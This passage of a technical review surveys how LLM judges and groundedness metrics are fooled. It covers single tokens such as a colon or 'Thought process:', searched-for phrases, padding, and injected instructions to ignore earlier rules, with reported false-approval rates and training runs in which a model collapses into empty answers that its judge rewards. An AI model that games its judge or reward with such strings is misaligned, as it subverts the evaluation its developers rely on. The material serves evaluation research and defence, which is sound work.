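so an item with seven votes for one answer and three for the other scores 21/45, or 47%. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the average ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The disagreements were concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average of about 5%, but about 40% on the items where it wavered at all. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

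Lukassen and colleagues subtract this noise:

excess = flip rate after the edit − flip rate on a plain repeat

The correction changed one of the main comparisons. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests by the raw flip rate, but in only three by the excess, because much of the LLM judges' apparent sensitivity was random variation.

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge that already disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so subtracting the rate at which it changes its verdicts without an edit can hide how unreliable it is. A judge that tossed a coin would change its verdict half the time with or without an edit, so its excess would be zero, the same as a perfect judge's. Reporting both rates avoids this problem. A judge can also be repeatable without being robust. On comparisons of answers to search questions,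 Hassell and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B changed under 0.5% of its verdicts on a repeat, but 14% to 16% after harmless edits.

Noise is especially misleading for an ensemble FPR. If each rejected answer had a 5% chance of approval on any run, ten strings with no effect would produce an ensemble FPR of 40%. Real noise clusters on close calls, so the true figure would be lower, but a fair baseline for ten strings is still ten runs without any string. Noise can also mislead a search for strings. At the same 5% rate, the best of 1,000 useless strings tried on 100 rejected answers would typically appear to flip about 13 of them. A string that really works should also work on answers that weren't used to choose it.

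To test whether the wording of an edit matters or just the presence of extra text, studies usually compare it with a harmless edit of about the same length. Lukassen and colleagues added a note that the AI assistant behind one response belonged to a particular group, such as women or refugees, and the typical decision model changed 3% of its verdicts beyond chance. A control note calling the assistant a software engineer changed 4%, so the 3% is not evidence of social bias.

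For groundedness, the control text must not contain a claim. Adding "This is well documented" to the Eiffel Tower answer could lower its correct score from 2/3 to 2/4, because a judge that splits the answer into claims may rightly count the new sentence as a fourth, unsupported claim.

It also matters which answers receive the edit. In the same study, fake citations made the decision models less likely to choose whichever response carried them. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse response had the citation, and fell to 41% when the better response had it. Someone who tested only bad answers would have concluded that fake citations do no harm. An FPR measures only how often the judge approves bad answers, so a study also needs to check how many good answers the judge still approves.

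An attack string can contain the right answer. Li, Wu and Liu used a search program to look for strings that would make one judge approve wrong answers to maths problems. The program returned 526 strings, but 491 of them contained a reference answer to at least one of the test problems. When a string contained the answer to the problem being judged, the judge was right to approve it.

Small tests give imprecise results. If a string flips 8 of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 4% to 15%. When a study tries several edits on each answer, the results are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow. Lukassen and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole items, each with all its edited versions. They called a judge biased only if the lower end of the interval exceeded 5 percentage points, so that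 a tiny but statistically detectable effect would not count.

### Replacing the answer or adding to it

In the replacement setting, the adversarial string is the whole answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured false positive rates this way, using strings as short as a single punctuation mark. The results are easy to interpret because an answer consisting of a colon is never correct, and nothing else in the answer could have affected the judge's verdict. But a person who wants a wrong answer approved would rarely submit only a colon, and a simple length check would catch it.

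In the append setting, the bad answer stays and the string follows it. Li, Wu and Liu built such a test by taking the reference answer to a different question, putting it in a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and adding the string at the end. This is closer to what a contestant or a student might do. It also needs its own baseline, because the judge may approve some of the wrong answers even without the string. Neither setting measures how often such strings appear in practice.

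The choice matters even more for groundedness. A colon contains no claims, so the formula from the first section gives 0 divided by 0, and the score is whatever the programmer chose to return in that case. A high score would then be a flaw in the program and wouldn't show that the string had influenced a model. The append setting avoids this because the answer still has claims to check.

### A ready-made set of tests

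Developers can run many of these checks with free software. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe an open-source library from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Given a set of texts and a judge, it generates edited versions of four main kinds:

- A label flip rewrites a text so that the correct verdict reverses, while the topic and structure stay the same.
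- A format edit changes only the layout, by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation.
- A paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the meaning.
- A length edit makes the text longer or shorter without changing its factual content.

The library also submits unedited texts repeatedly. A judge's score on each test is the share of items on which its verdict matches the expected one.

In RAND's trial, GPT-4o mini wrote the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked that each had the intended effect. Human reviewers could then accept, change or reject each edit. They made no changes for three of the four benchmarks. The fourth, AgentHarm, consists of records of AI agents at work. The reviewers had to alter 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records that the software had edited to create violations. Automatic editing was evidently much less reliable on long records than on single answers.

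The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm). Two of the other benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, concern harmful answers and mostly need a yes-or-no judgment. Persuade contains school essays, which the judges graded from 1 to 6. None of these benchmarks tests groundedness. The table gives the four judges' average score.

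| Test | FORTRESS (%) | HarmBench (%) | Persuade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |
| Format edits (three kinds) | 72.5 to 82.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Shorter version | 72.5 | – | 47.5 |
| No edit, repeated runs | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |

No judge did well on everything. On FORTRESS, the judges missed half of the reversed answers. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations, while the other three each caught 14. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, had the highest average on FORTRESS and HarmBench.

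The last row of the table casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' further conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. On the essays, the judges matched the expected grade only 37.5% of the time even without edits, so their low format scores there are weak evidence about the effect of layout. On FORTRESS, paraphrases did more damage than layout changes. Only HarmBench fits the conclusion. Dev and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they selected just ten texts from each of these three benchmarks. For a single judge, a score of 5 out of 10 has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 76%.

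Exact matching also makes the essay results look worse than they are. In one of the format tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the expected grade on half the essays, with a mean absolute error of 0.5, so every miss was by one grade. In another, its mean absolute error was 1.7, which is a much more serious failure.

The paraphrase and length tests on Persuade have a deeper problem, which the "movie" and "dish" example also showed. The edit may change the grade an essay deserves, because essay grades depend on the quality of the writing. If GPT-4o mini rewrites a twelve-year-old's essay and keeps only its meaning, a judge that grades the new version differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

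## Can one token or a short phrase change a verdict?

Some LLM judges approve answers that consist of a single punctuation mark. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this by accident while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied YES or NO, and the small model received a reward for every YES. During one run, the answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and most of its other answers were just as empty. The judge marked about 90% of all the answers correct.

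To see whether other judges made the same mistake, the researchers replaced the whole answer with each of ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word for "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used 933 to 6,000 questions from each of three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and two general ones (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning).

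The researchers tested twelve judges, two of which they had trained to resist such strings. The table shows the other ten. Each figure is a judge's false positive rate (FPR) averaged over the ten strings, so the ideal score is 0.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR (%) | NaturalReasoning (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
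| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Developers trained the last three models specifically to compare answers with references. The others are general-purpose models prompted to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A colon is an incomplete solution, so a vague instruction doesn't explain the high figures.

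A judge's result on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its result on another. Claude 4 Sonnet has the lowest false-approval rate of the general-purpose models on Multi-subject RLVR, where it never approved a blank space. On AIME, a set of olympiad-level problems, it approved a blank space 56% of the time. GPT-o1 did worst on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and almost never failed on AIME.

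The averages also don't show how much the results vary between strings. General-Verifier approved "Thought process:" for 87% of the AIME questions and "Solution" for 0.1%. A judge that rejects one or two strings in a test may therefore still approve another.

Other strings besides these ten also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones with embeddings close to those of the English strings, and tried several on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to 50.0% of the GSM8K questions, close to the 53.6% for the original sentence. But small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. On the same questions, the rate was 36.6% for "Solution:" and only 7.6% for "The solution".

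### Why a larger judge can do worse

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest FPR, but its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.10). FPR rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Across all five datasets, it averaged 12.6% for the 7-billion model and 66.8% for the 72-billion model.

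They tentatively suggest that a large model tends to solve the question itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and answers YES, even though the answer it was supposed to check is empty. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this openly. If this explanation is right, a judge that can't see the question should make fewer of these mistakes, because it has nothing to solve.

Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation fits mathematics much better than open-ended questions. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the effect of size. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate on GSM8K fell almost as steeply in relative terms, from 12.8% to 0.7%. The two LLaMA3 models had similar overall averages, 76.9%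 and 80.6%, although one is nearly nine times the size of the other.

### The gap between "No" and "Yes"

When a judge answers with one word, its verdict comes down to two logits. Li, Wu and Liu, whose *AdvJudge-Zero* the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2026, use the difference between them, which they call the logit gap:

F = z_No − z_Yes

F is the judge's logit for "No" minus its logit for "Yes", so the judge writes "No" when F is positive and "Yes" when it is negative. Suppose F is 0.6 for a wrong answer. Counting only those two words, "No" has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or 65%. Adding a string that lowers F by 0.9 brings it to −0.3, which gives "Yes" a probability of 57%. The verdict changes to "Yes", and a model in training would get a full reward instead of none. The same string would not have changed the verdict if F had started above 0.9.

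So a string's success rate depends on how far it shifts the gap and on how many bad answers the judge rejects only narrowly. An edit that flips many verdicts on one set of answers may flip few on another set with more obvious mistakes.

Li, Wu and Liu also looked at what the strings do inside the model. Just before it computes the logits, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. The gap is a weighted sum of these:

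F = w · h + b

where w is the difference between the model's weights for "No" and its weights for "Yes", and b is a constant. If a string changes the state by Δh, it changes the gap by w · Δh. For three small models, the researchers gathered the changes that successful strings had made and compared the average change with w. In Qwen2.5-7B, where h has 3,584 numbers, the cosine between the two was −0.175. Random directions would give a cosine near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the result is about ten standard deviations from chance.

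Li, Wu and Liu call this result descriptive, not causal. They examined only strings that had already reversed a verdict. If the gap was positive before the string and negative after it, w · Δh has to be negative, whatever made the string effective. The measurement therefore can't explain why a colon pushes the state in that direction and another character does not. The alignment is also weak in absolute terms. A cosine of −0.175 means the verdict direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the average change.

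The logit gap is also limited to judges that give their verdict immediately. Li, Wu and Liu checked this on 2,200 prompts, with and without added strings, and the verdict was always the first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026), however, tested five small judges with a prompt that asked for exactly one character, and found that they did not always begin with a permitted one. A program can still compare the two logits for the first token, but it may record a different verdict from the one the judge would go on to write.

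### A search for more strings

The ten strings in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* came from a failed training run and the researchers' own ideas. Li, Wu and Liu wanted to automatically find strings that a model might produce on its own during training. Their program has a model begin a solution to a question, keeps the most probable openings of up to seven tokens, and tests which ones change the same model's verdict from "No" to "Yes". Earlier searches that follow the model's gradients tend to produce gibberish, whereas the new strings were mostly text that a language model assigns a high probability.

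The search covered six general-purpose open models and four datasets, 24 combinations in all. In the replacement setting, the ensemble FPR exceeded 90% in 22 of them. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, at 69%, and Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-subject RLVR, at 79%. The ten older strings averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the datasets and 97% on GSM8K.

This comparison favours the new method, because it often tried hundreds of strings on each question instead of ten. The rates for single strings are a better measure of how vulnerable a judge is. Half of the strings flipped at least 30% of the answers, and a tenth flipped over 80%, though the search had selected these strings for their success. On Qwen3-30B, "Okay" followed by a comma flipped 50% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Without it, the judge approved at most 2% of them. About 37% of the strings found on one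 dataset also worked on at least one of the others.

Adding a string to a wrong answer was much less effective than replacing the answer with the string. Both columns in the table show ensemble rates averaged over the four datasets.

| Judge | String replaces the answer (%) | String follows a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0 | 23.0 |
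| Qwen3-4B | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6 | 3.5 |

The two tests did not use identical sets of strings, but that can hardly explain gaps this wide. A likelier reason is that a wrong answer gives the judge something to compare with the reference. If the reference is 120 and the answer says 45, the mismatch is probably too large for a short string to offset.

Even the right-hand column may overstate the danger, because each wrong answer had several hundred chances to pass, one for each string. With nothing added, the judges approved 0% to 2% of the wrong answers, but Li, Wu and Liu don't report a similar test with several hundred harmless endings. Some of the 23% for Qwen3-30B could be borderline cases where almost any extra text would have changed the verdict. The general-purpose judges also graded only 50 answers from each dataset, and the results for Llama-3.2-3B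 ranged from 2% on GSM8K to 62% on AIME.

Many of the strings that fool Omni-Judge, the most vulnerable judge in the append setting, imitate the hidden markers that separate speakers' turns in a chat. In another replacement test, which used strings found on other families of models, Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained such a marker or a suggestive word like "answer" or "yes". The rate for Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text works almost as well on that model.

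### Whether a model in training finds the strings

These tests show what would happen if an answer contained such a string. To see whether a model would produce one unprompted, Li, Wu and Liu repeated the kind of training in which Zhao and colleagues first found the problem. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Qwen3-30B as its judge, ten times on MATH and ten times on GSM8K. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000, which happened in five of the MATH runs and three of the GSM8K runs. Across all twenty runs, 88% of the wrongly approved answers were empty.

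A more capable model used the trick less. Three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 wrong approvals, all below the threshold for a collapse. The model solved more of the problems, so it could earn more of its rewards from correct answers.

The judge's results with ready-made strings did not predict what happened in training. Those strings often fooled Omni-Judge, but it caused no collapse when it served as the judge, because the small model never wrote anything resembling a chat marker. In the setup of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a string that the model writes about 4% of the time and the judge accepts about 10% of the time earns roughly one reward per training step, but a string the model never writes earns nothing, however often the judge would accept it.

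General-Verifier shows the opposite pattern. The ensemble of strings fooled it in less than 4% of cases on every dataset, but all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed. When an answer was missing or cut off, General-Verifier supplied one in its explanation and then approved it. Zhao and colleagues suspected large judges of doing something similar.

The low figure for General-Verifier is questionable. Li, Wu and Liu found that the ten older strings almost never fooled it, but Zhao and colleagues, using the same prompt, found that one of those strings fooled it on 87% of the AIME questions. The results may differ because General-Verifier normally reasons before it gives a decision, and Li, Wu and Liu read verdicts from the start of the output.

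### Phrases that raise a grade

Short strings can raise graded scores too. Li, Wu and Liu took strings that had worked on the yes-or-no verdicts of Llama-3.2-3B and tried them on LMUnit-70B, a much larger Llama model that grades responses from 1 to 5. They used 100 responses that people had rejected in favour of better ones. The share that got at least a 4 rose from 37.7% without any string to 80.9% with the strings. The second figure is an average over the best string of each length, so it applies to an attacker who already knows which strings work best on these responses, and a typical string would do worse.

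Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, had earlier built phrases to raise any text's grade. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average score most, and searched for the next word in the same way, stopping at four words. The search used FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, and needed only 40 summaries or 24 chatbot replies. They then added the phrases to the end of texts not used in the search.

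| What FlanT5-xl rated, from 1 to 5 | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries, consistency with the source | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Chatbot replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Chatbot replies, continuity with the conversation | 3.02 | 4.32 |

Consistency, the rating closest to groundedness, rose the least. The phrase closed about 42% of the gap to the maximum consistency score, compared with about 80% for the overall quality of the same summaries. But any rise in consistency is an error, because adding four nearly meaningless words can't make a summary more faithful to its source.

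The same phrases had much less effect when the judge compared two texts and chose the better one. An unedited text has a 50% chance of winning on average, and a phrase designed for this kind of judging raised that to between 51% and 57%, with the highest figure for consistency. Raina and colleagues suggest that an absolute score lets the attacker exploit any odd input that the model associates with a high grade. In a comparison, the phrase has to beat a real text each time, whatever that text contains.

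An attacker often can't run the real judge thousands of times, so the phrases were also tested on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases for continuity worked well on nearly all of these models. Those for summaries had mixed success, and shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5 than longer ones, perhaps because the later words suited FlanT5-xl specifically.

These models are now outdated, and some could barely do the task. Mistral-7B's absolute scores for consistency had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings, compared with 0.43 for GPT-3.5. An attack on such a weak judge is poor evidence of how a competent one would behave.

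### Strange strings and plain instructions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks on LLM judges using the RobustJudge framework. They started with deliberately bad answers that they had checked by hand, then let each attack modify them. Some attacks added manually written text, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions or a ready-made evaluation praising the answer. Others used an automatic search.

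On machine translation, with four judges, the most successful attack combined several handwritten tricks. It raised the score in 94.6% of cases by the researchers' measure, and made the judge prefer the bad translation to the reference in 51.1% of comparisons. Searching for strings of tokens or words, as Raina and colleagues had done, worked poorly. The searches ran on a different model from the judge and had a fixed budget, so a more determined attacker might have got further. Still, an attacker who can write a few sentences to the judge seems to have little need for such a string.

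The 94.6% needs some care, because of how Li, Xu and colleagues define success. They wanted to exclude cases where an edit really improved the answer, so they calculate

effect = (score after − score before) / 10 − (quality after − quality before)

where the scores run up to 10 and the quality measure, for translations, is an automatic comparison with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Any effect above zero is a success. Suppose a bad translation scores 3 both before and after the attack, while the added text lowers its measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45. The effect is 0.05, so the attack has succeeded, although the score never moved.

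The size of the effect is therefore more informative than the success rate. In a comparison of ten judges, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the mean effect was 0.118, or just over one point out of ten. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate was 92.1% and the mean effect was 0.256. One handwritten attack had an effect of 0.86 on that model, almost the whole scale. GPT-4o had the smallest mean effect of the ten, so newer models with stronger reasoning were not consistently safer.

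Results also varied by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the bad answer beat the reference in 69.6% of comparisons for news summaries, but in only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. The summary task is the closest to groundedness, since factual consistency was one of the judging criteria. These figures include any comparisons that the bad answer would have won without an attack.

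The wording of the judge's prompt also affected how often attacks succeeded. On translation, one attack succeeded against Mistral-7B in 37.5% of comparisons with a plain prompt and 96.3% with a popular, more detailed one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 73% across three prompts. Because success rates depend on both the model and the prompt, a team that uses its own prompt can't assume that a published figure applies.

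Li, Xu and colleagues also tested a commercial service, PAI-Judge from Alibaba Cloud, which returns scores from 0 to 10. Six ready-made attacks barely changed its scores for one flawed answer, and a search guided by the returned scores did not reliably raise them. The researchers then padded the answer with repetitive, irrelevant text without fixing its errors. As the padding grew, the overall score moved between about 4 and 8. A second version, PAI-Judge Plus, scored the answer about 1 at two padding lengths and about 8 at another.

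The researchers stress that they tested only one answer. They also couldn't see the service's model or prompt. Padding doesn't give attackers control of the judge if they can't predict whether it will produce a score of 1 or 8. But scores that vary this much when irrelevant text is added to the same flawed answer don't measure its quality.

### Newer judges, and ratings of groundedness

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. A sentence or two can still overturn the verdicts of some judges released in 2026, but the evidence on these newer models is thinner and concerns somewhat different edits. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested decision models, which don't write text, alongside ordinary LLM judges. A note addressed to the evaluator reversed 24% to 33% of the correct verdicts of one decision model, Kev-4B. When the answer simply asserted its own merit, Kev-4B's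 scores shifted enough to reverse 25%.

The strongest models, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus, chose correctly on 96% to 98% of 80 handwritten pairs that test for familiar judge biases, compared with 67.5% for Kev-4B when it chose directly between the two responses. But many of their verdicts changed when a response was rewritten in a different tone. GPT-5.6, used without reasoning, kept only 9% of its verdicts after rewrites that made a response sound angry but preserved its content. Opus kept about 42% after sad rewrites. These edits change a whole response rather than a token or phrase, so the results aren't direct evidence about the strings above. They do show that a judge can score well on tests of known biases and still have a serious weakness that those tests don't cover.

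Frontier models also change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine of them on 14 judging tasks by objecting after they had given a verdict. Fixed objections changed between 25% and 71% of the verdicts, and the changes almost always made the judges less accurate overall. This differs from editing an answer, because a judge normally gets no reply after its verdict. But the results suggest that even capable models decide many cases by small margins.

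We can mostly only infer how much of this applies to groundedness. The tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Li, Wu and Liu mostly concern correctness, where the judge has a short reference answer. No published study appears to have searched for single tokens that fool a prompted groundedness judge. The closest results are the rise of 0.47 in FlanT5-xl's consistency scores and RobustJudge's comparisons of news summaries, and neither comes from a RAG system.

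The logit gap arithmetic still applies to a groundedness judge that answers "Yes" or "No", because it chooses between two logits in the same way. The weakness of absolute scores applies too. A live system usually has only one answer to rate, so it can't easily use the more robust pairwise format.

The reason that empty answers pass correctness judges may not apply to groundedness judges. A correctness judge can solve the problem itself and match its own solution, instead of the empty answer, to the reference. A groundedness judge has no reference to match, but its knowledge from training could bring it close to accepting a true but unsupported claim, such as the one about Gustave Eiffel's company. A small edit would then be enough to raise the Eiffel Tower answer's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

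Claim decomposition should make it harder to change a verdict by adding only a token or two to the answer, because rewriting the answer as separate claims would probably remove a stray colon or "Okay". A judge that reads the whole answer at once still receives those tokens.

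## Can added text raise groundedness and factuality scores?

Adding a sentence with no facts to a summary can raise its groundedness score about as much as correcting the summary's errors. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found this with four small trained evaluators, but the same sentences barely changed a prompted LLM judge's scores. Although the title refers to factuality, all six evaluators in the 2025 version of the study rate groundedness, because they compare a summary with its source.

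| Evaluator | How it scores a summary | After a human correction | After a phrase with no facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts | No meaningful rise | Not among those fooled |
| SummaC-Conv | Tests whether the source implies the summary | No rise | Rises |
| UniEval | Puts a yes-or-no question to a small language model | Rises | Rises |
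| AlignScore | Splits the texts, scores the parts and combines the scores | Rises | Rises |
| MiniCheck | Uses a small model trained on synthetic examples | Rises | Rises |
| GPT-4o mini | Follows a prompt that asks for a score | Rises | Barely moves |

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace first measured how much scores differed between summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their sources and minimally edited versions that fixed the errors. They then had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in eight ways meant not to affect groundedness, such as paraphrasing, shortening or reordering the sentences. A sound evaluator should give higher scores to the corrected summaries but should not change its scores for the rewrites.

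Only the GPT-4o mini judge consistently did both. Some of the others changed their scores more after a harmless rewrite than after a correction. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a lower score when a rewrite introduced a negation, even though the meaning stayed the same. For example, one rewrite changed an author who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day to one who "did not realize" that it was not on that day. Some rewrites may have introduced real errors, since the researchers only spot-checked them. But *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found a related bias on 11 datasets, some of them from RAG. The five evaluators it tested underrated heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of the source.

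Evaluators that rely on surface features would behave this way. To check, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small network to predict human verdicts from simple measurements, such as word overlap, shared names and relative length. All six evaluators were most accurate on summaries that this network classified easily, and less accurate on those it confidently got wrong. Accuracy fell most for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. This doesn't prove that the evaluators use the same cues, because summaries that a simple network gets wrong may just be harder to judge.

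One of the eight rewrites added a sentence from the source, chosen to be as irrelevant to the summary as possible. It raised the scores of faulty summaries on every evaluator except QuestEval and the GPT-4o mini judge, in many cases by at least as much as correcting the error did. Some rise is legitimate if the score is the share of supported sentences. If two of a summary's three sentences are supported, adding a copied sentence makes it three of four, which should raise the score from 0.67 to 0.75. Correcting the error should raise it to 1.0, a gain four times as large. An evaluator that raises the score equally for both edits is therefore not just measuring the share of supported sentences.

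### Phrases that assert nothing about the topic

To find phrases that might raise scores, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each evaluator and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they joined into "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document, and varied its wording slightly for each evaluator.

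These phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck when submitted in their place. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, a gain comparable to that from a human correction. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller models.

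In one example from Ramprasad and Wallace, AlignScore gives 0.33 to the summary "The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013". Adding "The summary entails the information the document discusses" raises the score to 0.76. They call their examples cherry-picked, so the size of this jump isn't typical. Four of the examples also include a score for the phrase alone, and these suggest how the added phrase raises scores.

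| Evaluator | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score equals the average, as it would if the evaluator scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. In that case, the phrase raises the average through its own nearly perfect score, without improving the original summary's score. The combined scores for SummaC-Conv and AlignScore are higher than the average, so the phrase must have some further effect on those scores.

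Neither phrase deserves a high score. The first is a fragment. The second is false whenever the summary contains an error, so an evaluator that treats it as a claim should lower the score.

One could object that the inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the developers trained or tested the evaluators on. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these tools as able to compare any document with any summary, so it isn't clear what would count as in distribution. Their reply is convincing when someone has a stake in the score, because that person can choose the input. It is less convincing for a team that monitors its own system and never sees a summary ending in "the document discusses". But even that team would see summaries with an irrelevant sentence copied from the source, and those also got inflated scores.

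### The prompted judge and its own knowledge

Neither phrase changed GPT-4o mini's scores much, and it reliably scored corrected summaries higher than faulty ones. This result matters as much as the failures, because many developers now use prompted judges for this work. The phrases may have had little effect because GPT-4o mini gives the whole summary a single score, so there is no average for an extra sentence to raise.

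However, the test was fairly easy for GPT-4o mini. The researchers pooled the word patterns from all six evaluators instead of searching for phrases that worked on this judge. When Raina and colleagues ran such a search on FlanT5-xl, a weaker prompted model, it did raise consistency scores. The phrases also didn't contain instructions to the judge. The study therefore shows only that a bare assertion of quality doesn't affect GPT-4o mini's scores, and other added text might still influence them.

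GPT-4o mini's own weakness appeared when the source contradicted what it had learned in training. For this test, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset of claims taken from Wikipedia. Each true claim has a false variant, and each article has a counterfactual version, rewritten to support the false claim. This gives four combinations:

| Source | Supported summary | Unsupported summary |
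|---|---|---|
| Factual | True | False |
| Counterfactual | False | True |

With a factual source, the judge can get the right result by checking either whether the source supports the summary or whether the summary is true, but with a counterfactual source, only the first check works. The difference between the judge's scores for supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller with counterfactual sources. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases with counterfactual sources, compared with 0.2% with factual ones.

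The low error rate of 3.1% suggests that the judge usually used the source. But a live system has to decide whether a single answer passes, which is harder than ranking two summaries correctly. As the gap narrows, a true but unsupported answer is more likely to pass. If the 2019 guidebook gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres and an answer gives the current 330, a judge whose training data included the new height may accept the answer as grounded. Outdated documents are common in RAG systems, so this problem can occur without anyone planting false information.

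Judges that compare an answer with a reference have the same weakness. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that conflicted with the judges' knowledge and found that the judges often failed to follow them. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge. It also suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse, but this is inferred from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between a text and its memory, not from a test of GPT-5.2 as a judge.

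### Why a ratio can be padded

Claim decomposition should offer some protection against such phrases. But its score is the share of claims that are supported, so adding supported claims can raise it, as the facts about Tokyo Tower did for the Eiffel Tower answer.

The best-known ratio of this kind is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Like the Ragas groundedness score, it divides the number of supported claims in a response by the total number of claims. A model's score is the average over the responses in which it didn't decline to answer. Min and colleagues applied it to biographies, because the facts in them are usually specific and undisputed, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. FActScore measures support from one trusted source, though people use it as a measure of factuality.

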